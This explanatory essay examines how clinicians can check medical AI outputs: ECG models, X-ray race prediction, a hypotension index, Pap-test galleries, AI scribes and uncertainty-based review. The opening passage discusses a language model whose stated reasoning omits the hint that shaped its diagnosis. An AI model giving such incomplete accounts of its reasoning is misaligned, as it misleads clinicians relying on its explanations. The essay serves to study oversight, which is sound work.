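*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests judge written reasoning too harshly, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point, since any short explanation leaves things out, and the surgery and the pulse may have contributed to the answer. But it doesn't help this doctor much, because the explanation left out the hint, which she most needed to know about.

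She could learn more by running the case again without the referring doctor's suspicion. If the model still reports a clot, that result is at least partly independent of the suspicion. She might need to do this several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Reading the original argument more carefully would not help, since it was sound.

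## Whether a person can see in the data what the model used

The doctor with the breathless patient could at least understand every fact the language model cited. Other models respond to patterns in a recording that no clinician has learnt to recognise. With these models, a clinician can see the entire input in a drill-down view and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion is right.

### Ten seconds of heartbeat

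A standard ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, for ten seconds. At 500 samples a second, each lead produces 5,000 voltages, for a total of 60,000. The whole tracing fits on one sheet of paper, where the cardiologist can see all of it.

A neural network can use these values in combination. It might respond when a voltage in one lead is slightly high and a voltage in another lead, 40 milliseconds later, is slightly low. There are about 1.8 billion possible pairs among 60,000 values, and someone who examined one pair a second, day and night, would need 57 years to get through them. There are also about 36 trillion groups of three.

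These totals somewhat overstate the problem. The machine calculates four of the 12 leads from two others, so only eight contain separate information, which cuts the number of pairs to about 800 million. Neighbouring samples are also nearly identical.

A more serious reply is that cardiologists read the shapes in a tracing, not the individual samples. They reduce it to perhaps a few dozen facts, such as the heart rate, the width of the QRS complex and the direction of the T waves. Such facts were enough in the case of the 3.2-second pause.

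Showing clinicians the raw data helps them check an AI's answer when they know the pattern that settles the question. A rough test is to give experts the same data without the AI and see whether they can answer the question. If they can't, showing them the data beside the AI's answer is unlikely to make them good judges of that answer.

### A weak heart behind a normal-looking tracing

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low figure means the heart is pumping weakly. Doctors measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, because they historically had no reliable way to detect a low one from an ECG, as *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* notes.

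In 2019, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a neural network to detect weak pumping of the heart from ECGs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* reports that they used data from 44,959 patients and tested the network on another 52,870, with an AUC of 0.93 for an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The same review describes a different model that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85, even among 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors had judged normal. That model predicted death rather than weak pumping, but the result suggests that an ECG can look normal to a doctor and still contain useful information.

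EAGLE, a 2021 trial of the Mayo network, tested what happens when clinicians receive such results. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes the alert for a positive result as an email suggesting an echocardiogram, with a report that briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. A doctor who doubted the result could order the echocardiogram or call the number, but had no abnormal beat or interval to look for on the tracing.

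The trial covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. Doctors with the AI did not order significantly more echocardiograms overall, so they seem to have been better at choosing which patients to scan.

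Newer trials agree. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested alerts on 13,631 hospital inpatients and also found more cases. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined both trials with a smaller one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening increased new diagnoses by about 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. (Their text rates the certainty of this evidence as high and their table rates it as low. The table seems nearer the mark, because the doctors knew who had AI results and the Nigerian trial also used a digital stethoscope.)

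In the two larger trials, only about 20% and 34% of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had a low ejection fraction. Most flags were therefore false alarms, and a cardiologist could not have reliably identified them by rereading the ECGs.

### EchoNext and the limits of expert reading

EchoNext, a newer model from NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University, screens for several kinds of structural heart disease, including faulty valves. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised it and that a company is bringing it to a platform used by nearly two-thirds of US physicians. In a 2025 study of 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext scored 77% and cardiologists scored 64%. These scores are only roughly comparable because TechTarget describes the first as the share of heart problems found and the second as accuracy.

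The same article describes a man who came to an emergency room with a cough and worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors diagnosed an asthma flare-up and sent him home. EchoNext later flagged the ECG from that visit, an echocardiogram revealed a weakened heart, and he eventually had a transplant. The hospital had the raw data from the start, but it had no reason to order the scan. (One success doesn't show how often the flags are right, of course.)

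Experts can learn some of what these models detect. Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model*, trained models on 178 measurements that the ECG machine takes automatically, instead of on the raw voltages, and then extracted the best model's criteria. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, report that there were six, including low voltage and a prolonged QT interval (the time the lower chambers take to contract and recover). Cardiologists' accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.9% after they studied the criteria.

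So part of the signal was visible to anyone who knew what to look for, and training can change what people are able to see. But the cardiologists still got about a quarter of the tracings wrong. The model also used only measurements that already had names, so a person could learn its criteria. A deep network that reads raw voltages may use other criteria. Heat maps do little to identify those because, for weak pumping, they mostly highlight the QRS complexes and T waves, the main features of any ECG.

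Simpler models could give clinicians more to check. In *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026) used data from 21,471 patients to build models that take only numerical ECG measurements. A clinician could compare each measurement with the tracing, so a hospital might reasonably prefer such a model if it came close to a deep network's accuracy.

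Much of the field is moving towards models that learn their own features from unlabelled data. Bollmann and colleagues describe a model that first learnt from 800,035 ECGs without diagnoses attached, then from a smaller set with known results. At hospitals outside its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.949 for detecting an ejection fraction below 35%, compared with 0.894 for a version without the first stage. Nobody showed the model which features matter to doctors during that first stage. This may be one reason it works well, but it also gives cardiologists even less reason to expect to recognise what it learnt.

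### Race in a chest X-ray

Cardiologists know roughly what the model for weak pumping is detecting, but researchers in an older study could not find out how their models worked. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict whether patients had recorded their race as Asian, Black or White. For X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

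The researchers first looked for something that differs between groups and might give race away. They tested how well each candidate predicted race without the image, and what happened when they removed the information about bone density from the image:

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
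| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |

The researchers then looked for the part of the image that the model used to predict race. They divided X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. A single square usually gave almost the same result as the whole picture. When they covered the areas that heat maps had marked, performance fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. The model also still predicted race well after they filtered out everything except fine texture, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

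An earlier, smaller study by Jabbour and colleagues conflicts with this. Their model reached an AUC of only 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the difference came from how that model was trained, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the data.

A network trained to find disease could also learn to recognise race and use it as a shortcut. If the hospitals that supplied the training data had often overlooked a certain lung disease in Black patients, the network might learn to report that disease less often for them. A radiologist who looked at an X-ray the network had misread might notice the missed disease, but nothing in the image would connect the error to the patient's race.

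Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognise race, but not that diagnostic networks rely on it. Their claim that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups therefore goes further than their experiments. They have some grounds for concern, since earlier research had found that X-ray models were more likely to label Black patients and women as healthy when they were ill. They recommend checking every model's performance by race, sex and age, which a hospital can do without knowing whether or how the network recognises race.

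### A warning about falling blood pressure

Critics of the Hypotension Prediction Index found a problem that no patient's data could have revealed. The index is software from Edwards Lifesciences that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. A thin tube in an artery records the pressure wave of each heartbeat. The software measures features of the wave, such as how steeply it rises, and combines them into a number from 0 to 100. In research and practice, the usual threshold for acting is 85.

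Anaesthetists can also open a secondary screen with blood-flow values, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, to help them decide how to respond to a warning. For example, a patient who has lost blood may need fluid, while one whose blood vessels have relaxed may need a drug to tighten them. The screen doesn't show how the features of the pressure wave combined to produce an index of 90.

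The developers defined low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 millimetres of mercury. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that, in the first published results, the index detected 88% of episodes 15 minutes ahead and stayed low in 87% of the comparison cases (its specificity). The AUC was 0.95.

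The researchers Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that the choice of data had inflated these figures. The developers took their examples of stable patients only from periods when the pressure was above 75, leaving out the "grey zone" between 65 and 75. The examples from before an episode had no such limit, so they could include pressures in that range.

Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 72, and within 15 minutes 40 of them fall below 65 while the other 60 stay at 72. A crude alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is under 75 would be wrong for those 60. But the developers' selection leaves them out and counts the 40 who fell as correct warnings, so the alarm would have a perfect record at that pressure. An index could therefore score well in such a test largely by following the current pressure, which is already on the monitor.

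An anaesthetist could not have discovered this problem at the bedside. The pressure wave was real, and the features and blood-flow values may have been accurate. Experience would not have helped much, because anaesthetists act on the warnings. If the anaesthetist gives a drug when the index reaches 90 and the pressure stays up, the drug may have prevented an episode or the warning may have been false. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the problem by examining how the developers had chosen their data.

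Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), several of whom are employees of Edwards, the index's maker, acknowledge in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* that the original validation excluded the grey zone and that tests should reflect real use. They reanalysed nine earlier studies using two methods. Putting the grey zone back is the right response to the complaint about missing patients, but to show that the waveform features are useful, a study also has to compare the index with an alarm based on blood pressure alone.

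Other tests show how much the results depend on the setting. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms* reports an AUC of 0.93 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead and 0.84 for fifteen minutes ahead, in 305 patients. At a threshold of 30, sensitivity and specificity were both 86% five minutes ahead, but those figures don't apply if an anaesthetist waits for the index to reach 85. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79% at a threshold of 85, in patients breathing without a ventilator.

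Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what happens to patients. In a 2021 trial with 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, treatment guided by the index reduced a combined measure of the depth and duration of low blood pressure from 0.50 to 0.16. In a three-hour operation, that is like cutting the time at a pressure of 60 from 18 minutes to about six. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure, which suggests that some received more treatment than they needed.

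An earlier pilot trial with 214 patients found no reduction in low blood pressure. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* explains that the pilot's investigators thought anaesthetists might not have followed the alerts, partly because the warnings came too late and the treatment instructions were complicated. Both trials compared the index with standard care, so even the successful one can't show whether the waveform features helped or whether an earlier alarm and a treatment plan would have worked as well without them.

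### One genetic variant or several thousand

In genetics, the same sample can produce both data that people can inspect and a conclusion that they can't. A sequencing machine produces *reads*, short stretches of DNA often about 150 letters long. Software lines them up against a reference genome and reports *variants*, the places where the patient's DNA differs.

Suppose a model reports that one letter in a gene has changed. A specialist needs to check only that position, out of about three billion in the genome, and can open the reads that cover it, stacked in rows. If 19 of 40 reads show the new letter, the patient probably inherited it from one parent. If only four show it, and always near the end of the read, where errors are more common, the specialist will suspect a mistake. In a tumour, though, four out of 40 could be real, because only some of the cells may have the mutation.

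The reads can show that the variant exists but not that it causes disease. Software can predict the variant's effect, but *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard rules for classifying variants count such a prediction only as supporting evidence. Strong evidence about what a variant does requires a validated laboratory experiment, and for many genes none is available.

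Suppose the software instead reports a high inherited risk of heart disease, based on 5,000 variants. For each variant, it multiplies the number of copies the patient has (zero, one or two) by a weight, then adds up the results. A variant with a weight of 0.02 adds 0.04 for a patient with two copies. Checking the reads for all 5,000 variants would take 83 hours at one minute each.

Even if every variant turned out to be real, the specialist would not know whether the score was right. The weights come from studies of large populations and may not suit a patient whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. The score isn't a black box, because anyone with the list of weights can repeat the sum, but the specialist can't tell from one patient's DNA reads whether a weight of 0.02 should have been 0.01.

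### Tests, repeats and audits

When clinicians can't see the relevant pattern, they need another way to check the conclusion, which for a suspected weak heart is an echocardiogram. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test of an FDA-cleared ECG tool on 13,960 patients at four US health systems. The tool detected 84.5% of patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and correctly cleared 83.6% of the others. At the disease rate these results imply, about 78 of every 1,000 patients would have a weak heart. The tool would flag about 217 people, and echocardiograms would confirm a weak heart in 66 and rule it out in the other 151.

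Clinicians don't need to understand the flag if they order the scan, but the scan can't help the 12 or so patients the tool missed if only flagged patients get one. It also can't help flagged patients if nobody orders it, and about half of them had no follow-up in both EAGLE and the trial by Tsai and colleagues. Another 2,040 of the original 16,000 tracings did not meet the tool's technical requirements, and counting those patients lowers the detection rate from 84.5% to 76.5%.

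A normal scan doesn't always mean the AI found nothing. In the 2019 Mayo study, people with a positive ECG result and a normal echocardiogram were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later. The tool was wrong about their hearts on the day of the scan but may have detected an early sign of disease. A doctor could reasonably repeat the scan in a year or two, though trials have not yet shown when these patients should return.

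Repeating the original measurement is cheaper, and it can expose errors that come and go. If a second ECG gives a very different result an hour later, a loose electrode or a restless patient may have caused the first one. But a model that consistently misreads a certain kind of heart will probably make the same mistake twice. Measuring with a different instrument is a stronger check. An anaesthetist who doubts the pressure reading from an arterial line can inflate a cuff on the patient's arm. The cuff will confirm or correct the current pressure, but it can't verify the model's prediction.

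Someone has to audit the model to find errors that appear only across many patients. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) audited EchoNext-Mini, a public version of EchoNext, using ECGs and later echocardiograms from 45,878 patients. The model's AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, slightly below the 0.820 on the developers' own test data.

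The audit also found large errors in the model's probabilities for individual conditions. On average, the model gave patients a 38.8% chance of significant fluid around the heart, but only 0.6% had it. For a narrowed aortic valve, the average prediction was 40.4% and the actual rate was 5.1%. The scores still ranked patients fairly well, and a simple correction based on how common each condition was in the training data largely fixed the problem. As with any calibration error, a clinician could not have detected this one from a single patient's tracing.

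Hospitals can run such audits only if they have access to the model and their own patients' results. Bollmann and colleagues report that researchers trying to compare published AI models for detecting weak heart pumping from ECGs could obtain only four of the 51 for independent testing.

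## Whether the view leaves out what matters

Confirming the 3.2-second pause does not help the cardiologist find the one that the network missed at 5:40 the same morning. A drill-down view leaves out important data less often when the software searches the recording well. When it does leave something out, a person is more likely to find it if the rest of the recording is easy to search.

### Ten strips out of two weeks

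A heart that averages 70 beats a minute will beat about 1.4 million times in 14 days. If the report includes ten eight-second strips, they contain about 93 of those beats, or roughly one in every 15,000. Checking the strips takes a few minutes. Looking at the whole recording would take about 11 hours, even at only two seconds for each recorded minute.

Compressing the recording into a chart reveals only some of what the view leaves out. A chart of the heart rate in each minute would make an hour of very fast beats obvious, but the 3.2-second pause would be too small a change to notice. The patient's heart was beating every 1.2 seconds before the pause, or 50 times a minute, and the pause lowers that minute's count only to about 48.

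An easier precaution is to choose some strips without using the AI's conclusions. Many monitors have a button for patients to press when they feel unwell. If the view always includes the tracing from those moments, the cardiologist can see what the heart was doing during a dizzy spell even if the network labelled the rhythm normal. This doesn't help with a pause in the heartbeat while the patient is asleep.

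### DeepRhythmAI against the technicians

Technicians usually choose the episodes a physician sees. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could choose them instead. Physicians would then see only the episodes the software selected, and no person would look at most of the recording.

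The software was DeepRhythmAI, a group of neural networks made by Medicalgorithmics, which employs some of the paper's authors. The researchers ran it on recordings that averaged 14 days, from 14,606 US patients. Technicians had already analysed them in their normal work, with help from an older algorithm. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled 5,235 short strips beat by beat without seeing either set of labels.

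The study counted a critical arrhythmia as missed only if a method overlooked every episode of it in the recording. This definition is sensible because a cardiologist who sees four of a patient's five long pauses can still make the diagnosis.

| Measure | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
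| Share of reported critical arrhythmias that were real | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Sensitivity for pauses of 2.0 to 3.5 seconds | 97.8% | 48.8% |

The invented 3.2-second pause belongs in the last row, since the study called a pause critical only from 3.5 seconds. Technicians missed about half of these shorter pauses. (Some may have seen them and not thought them worth labelling.)

The technicians could see the entire recording but still missed far more than the software did. They were about eight times as likely as DeepRhythmAI to miss a critical arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. Giving a person all the data is therefore a poor remedy for omissions if there is too much to search properly.

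The software's disadvantage was that it gave more false alarms, in about one in six recordings compared with one in 14 for the technicians. Physicians can reject a false alarm by looking at the strip, so this seems a good trade-off. It is less attractive for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Only 27% of the software's reports of this rhythm lasting ten seconds or more were correct, and a physician who rejects about three in four of them may start to look less carefully. Johnson and colleagues do not report reading times, so the extra work for physicians is unknown.

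Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they also could not count arrhythmias that both methods missed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Of every 1,000 critical arrhythmias that at least one method found, the technicians found 803, and the software missed 14 of those, or 1.7%. If the software also missed 1.7% of the arrhythmias that the technicians overlooked, then both methods missed three or four more. The true number is probably higher, because an arrhythmia that is hard for technicians to recognise is likely to be hard for software too.

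Some services already rely on software for much of the search. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a screening trial that used heart-monitoring patches, iRhythm's algorithm picked candidate findings and technicians reviewed them. The researchers received a report and did not reread the tracings.

### From 22 fields to 30 objects

In a Pap test, a laboratory looks for abnormal cells in a sample from the cervix. Tools that choose cells for a person to review date back to PAPNET in the 1990s. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in the United States in 2003, selects 22 fields of view on the slide. The cytologist (a specialist in examining cells) can finish the case if all 22 look normal, but must review the whole slide if any looks abnormal.

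The newer Genius system, also made by Hologic, replaces the microscope with a screen. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the system scans a slide of 5,000 to 100,000 cells into an image of more than six billion pixels. A neural network then selects 30 objects, each a cell or a cluster of cells, and arranges them in five rows. The reviewer can open 30 more. If each of the first 30 objects were a single cell, they would make up 0.06% of the cells on a 50,000-cell slide.

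The reviewer must look at the whole gallery and, if still uncertain, examine the glass slide under a microscope. The full image is also on the screen beside the gallery, so the reviewer can search anywhere in it. But if the gallery omits what is abnormal, it will look normal, and the reviewer will have little reason to search further.

In the study behind the FDA's decision, teams at four laboratories read 1,960 usable slides by microscope alone, then with the ThinPrep imager, then with Genius, at least two weeks apart. An expert panel supplied the reference diagnoses. Genius received clearance in 2024, so these results describe an early version:

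| Measure | Microscope alone | ThinPrep imager | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for high-grade changes or cancer | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| Specificity for high-grade changes or cancer | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Abnormal slides called normal | 9.9% | 8.4% | 8.3% |

The gallery did not increase omissions overall, but reviewers using Genius called the slide normal in four of 96 cancer readings, compared with one of 96 by microscope. Three teams read each slide, so the four misses could have come from as few as two slides. That is too few to establish whether Genius is worse than the microscope for cancer.

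A cancer may be missed because the gallery left out the important cells or because the reviewer misread them. The first is more worrying for a drill-down view, because looking at the gallery more carefully would not help. A smaller test suggests that such omissions are uncommon. Three cytologists examined galleries from 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times, and always found at least one abnormal object. But in 8% of their evaluations of the five cancer slides, they saw nothing they would have called cancer.

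The averages also combine very different results from individual laboratories. At one, sensitivity for high-grade changes or cancer rose from 54.4% by microscope to 83.8% with Genius, while at another it fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. A laboratory whose cytologists already find most abnormal slides may therefore gain nothing from the gallery or do worse with it.

Genius clearly saves time. In Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, two pairs of reviewers read 1,500 routine cases with both Genius and the ThinPrep imager. They averaged 70 seconds a case with Genius and 138 with the imager. They recognised 74 of 87 abnormal cases with Genius and 66 with the imager, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers treated the original diagnosis as correct, so they would have counted it as an error if a Genius reviewer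 found an abnormality that the original reader had missed. Two of the authors work for Hologic.

An older comparison at the University of Michigan had similar results. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) reports average times of 3.2 minutes with Genius and 5.9 by microscope. According to its tables, reviewers called 40 of 155 abnormal cases normal with Genius and 48 by microscope. These rates may overstate how often reviewers missed visible abnormalities, because the researchers made new slides from leftover fluid and some of those slides may not have contained any abnormal cells.

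### Boxes on a capsule video

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel. The video is long, and a bleeding spot may be visible in only a few frames. Software can cut the video down to the frames it flags as suspicious, or keep the whole video and mark suspicious areas. Cutting the video can save more time, but readers won't see a lesion that appears only in discarded frames unless they go back to the full video.

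The SEE-AI model uses the second design and draws boxes around eight kinds of lesion. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) tested it on 249 examinations from six hospitals, with two readers who each worked with and without it. Of 1,550 confirmed lesions, the readers missed 211 without the boxes and 18 with them. Their average reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7 with the boxes.

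Part of that success may come from a low confidence threshold, which makes the software mark doubtful areas as well as obvious lesions. With the whole video available, readers might also see lesions the software missed, though they may pay less attention to frames it hasn't marked.

Other evidence also shows that AI helps readers find lesions, but it conflicts on false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, gives a pooled sensitivity of 92.4% with AI and 86.0% without it, but a specificity of 53.7% with AI and 99.8% without it. With AI, readers would therefore report a lesion in about 46 of every 100 people who had none. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a prospective study at several hospitals, found better specificity with AI.

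The same paper mentions an earlier study of 138 patients by Spada and colleagues, in which AI-assisted readers found more bleeding lesions than conventional readers. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a 2025 systematic review that looked for effects on outcomes such as transfusions and repeat bleeding, calls the benefits to patients uncertain.

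### Missing sentences in a clinical note

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some tools link each sentence to the part of the conversation that supports it, much as TDScreen links a movement to the video. If the note gives a dose of metformin, the doctor can click on it to check what the patient said. But if the patient also mentioned losing weight and the note leaves that out, the doctor has no link to that part of the conversation.

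Omissions are the most common error in AI scribe notes. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight acted consultations and compared their notes with checked transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, with a median of one to six per consultation, depending on the product. The missing information included family history, smoking and medication details.

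Doctors gave a high severity rating to only 5.3% of omissions, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation) and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for most of the serious errors. Out of 1,000 errors, about 838 would be omissions, 44 of them serious, and the other 162 would include about 29 serious ones. A doctor who opened every link and judged every sentence correctly could therefore catch about 40% of the serious errors. To catch the rest, the doctor would have to remember the missing detail or happen to notice it in the transcript.

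Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in clinics at the University of California, Davis. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. About one draft in 19 contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

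The 18% omission rate is much lower than Draper and colleagues' results would suggest, but the two studies looked at different products and counted different things. The Davis physicians reported only information that they would have put in the note themselves, and they relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, while Draper's team had a transcript. Physicians could not have reported a missing detail that they had forgotten, so 18% may be too low.

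Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) completely unedited. A correct note needs no changes, so this figure doesn't show how many notes they failed to check, or whether anyone compared the notes with what the patient said.

The transcript may be incomplete too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions from all six scribes it tested, and repeated or missing words in several transcripts. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), an interpreter left out parts of simulated consultations. Of nine such omissions, six carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's. In one example, the patient admitted to poor hearing, but the interpreter didn't pass this on. A doctor who checked the note against the interpreter's words would find that they matched.

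Listing every missing detail would not solve the problem, because a note that leaves nothing out is a transcript. *For the record*, a 2026 review, points out that deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgement. Omissions are easier to spot when the doctor knows in advance what the record should contain. A medication list, for example, needs a name, strength and dose for each drug, so an empty space is easy to see. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Ten of those were omissions, and the other 36 were incorrect entries, such as the wrong strength, which a doctor could check against the video.

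### Random samples of unselected data

People can check a random sample of what the software did not select, but this rarely reveals what it missed in an individual patient. If a 14-day recording contains one unreported pause, 100 randomly chosen minutes have about a 0.5% chance of including it. The same sample has a 63% chance of including an arrhythmia that is present in 1% of all minutes, but software is less likely to overlook every episode of such a frequent arrhythmia.

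Sampling works better as a test of the software. Suppose a hospital reviews complete recordings in which DeepRhythmAI reported nothing critical. If DeepRhythmAI misses a critical arrhythmia in about 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, the hospital would need to review about 940 recordings to have a 95% chance of including even one miss. At 11 hours each, that would take more than 10,000 hours. Technicians with good software could work much faster, but they would overlook some of the arrhythmias DeepRhythmAI missed.

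Cervical screening laboratories have long used sampling. US rules require them to rescreen some negative slides before reporting the results, and screeners should not know in advance which slides these will be. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that handled 512,177 cases over 27 months and gave 12.7% of them a quality-control review. Its cytologists do these reviews on the glass slide with a microscope, although they now use Genius for routine screening. This is the right way to look for omissions, because a second person who saw the same gallery would also miss the cells it left out.

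Rescreening with a microscope takes a lot of time, however. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* gives three to five minutes a slide for microscope review, and the cytologists in Cantley and colleagues' study took about seven. At five minutes each, the 127 rescreens in every 1,000 cases would take over ten hours. Going by Murphy and colleagues' figures, Genius saves about 19 hours per 1,000 cases compared with the ThinPrep imager, so rescreening would use up more than half of the time saved.

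After the laboratory adopted Genius, the average number of cases per cytologist per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. Among eight cytologists whom Weatherhead and colleagues studied more closely, the four who did all the quality-control rescreening gained only about 5 to 17 cases a day, while the other four gained about 42 to 61. The rescreeners were also more experienced, already faster and busy with other microscope work, so rescreening explains only part of the difference.

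### Full review after a positive finding

The ThinPrep imager's rule, which requires a full review after any abnormal field, takes less time because it applies to few slides. In Murphy and colleagues' study, reviewers using the imager called only 6.3% of slides abnormal. At that rate, 1,000 cases would need 63 full reviews, which would add about five hours if each took five extra minutes.

The rule can prevent a reviewer from underestimating a disease. For example, a cytologist who sees slightly abnormal cells in one field may find high-grade changes elsewhere on the slide. The rule could also help in capsule endoscopy, since a patient with one bleeding spot may have another. But it doesn't help when all 22 fields look normal and the abnormal cells are elsewhere on the slide.

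### The complete record beside the draft

A third remedy is to show all the relevant data, whether or not the AI mentions them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a page for preparing reports to patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. A language model drafts each section from medication lists, home measurements and a short dialogue with the patient. Charts covering the same period appear beside the text. If the draft describes blood pressure as stable but the chart shows four high readings in the last week, the doctor can see the omission without searching for it.

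The system also has two safeguards against missing data. The draft marks where data are missing instead of filling the gaps with guesses, and a fixed rule marks the case as urgent if the patient has skipped an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading. Neither safeguard would reveal that the model had ignored a reading in the record, so the doctor still needs the chart to catch that error.

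Three physicians tested the page on 24 cases and changed an average of 8.3% of the content. They found one minor safety concern and no serious ones. Zhang and colleagues did not plant omissions in the drafts, so the test can't show how many omissions the charts would help doctors catch.

The physicians also reported no time savings. They rated time saved at 4.79 on average, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the doctors checked everything, since they would have to answer for any mistake. The ratings are impressions from only three people rather than measured times, but the explanation is plausible. Complete charts are also practical here because a month of daily blood pressure readings is only about 30 points, which a doctor can take in at once. That isn't possible with 1.4 million heartbeats or a slide of 50,000 cells.

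## Whether uncertainty scores send the right cases to review

A month of blood pressure readings fits on one chart, but with larger inputs clinicians can look closely at only some cases, and the software often selects them. If it selects cases by their uncertainty scores, clinicians don't review the errors it makes with high confidence. How much review helps therefore depends on how many errors are in cases with high uncertainty scores.

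### 10,000 cases and 500 errors

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. The system flags the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence, and these include 250 of the errors. Reviewers fix 200 of these errors but also overturn 30 of the 750 correct answers they see. That leaves 330 errors: 250 that nobody reviewed, 50 that reviewers missed and 30 that reviewers introduced.

The flag is useful here because one in four flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in 36 of the others. If the system had flagged 1,000 answers at random, about 50 would have been wrong. The same reviewers would have corrected 40 of those but changed 38 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 498 errors. With the actual flag, 330 errors remain, and perfect reviewers could remove only 80 of them. The other 250 are in unflagged answers, so catching them would require a better flag or a different threshold.

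The table shows how the results change with the threshold, assuming reviewers always fix 80% of the errors they see and overturn 4% of the correct answers. The number of errors in each flagged group is invented.

| Cases flagged | Errors among them | Errors fixed | Correct answers overturned | Errors never reviewed | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
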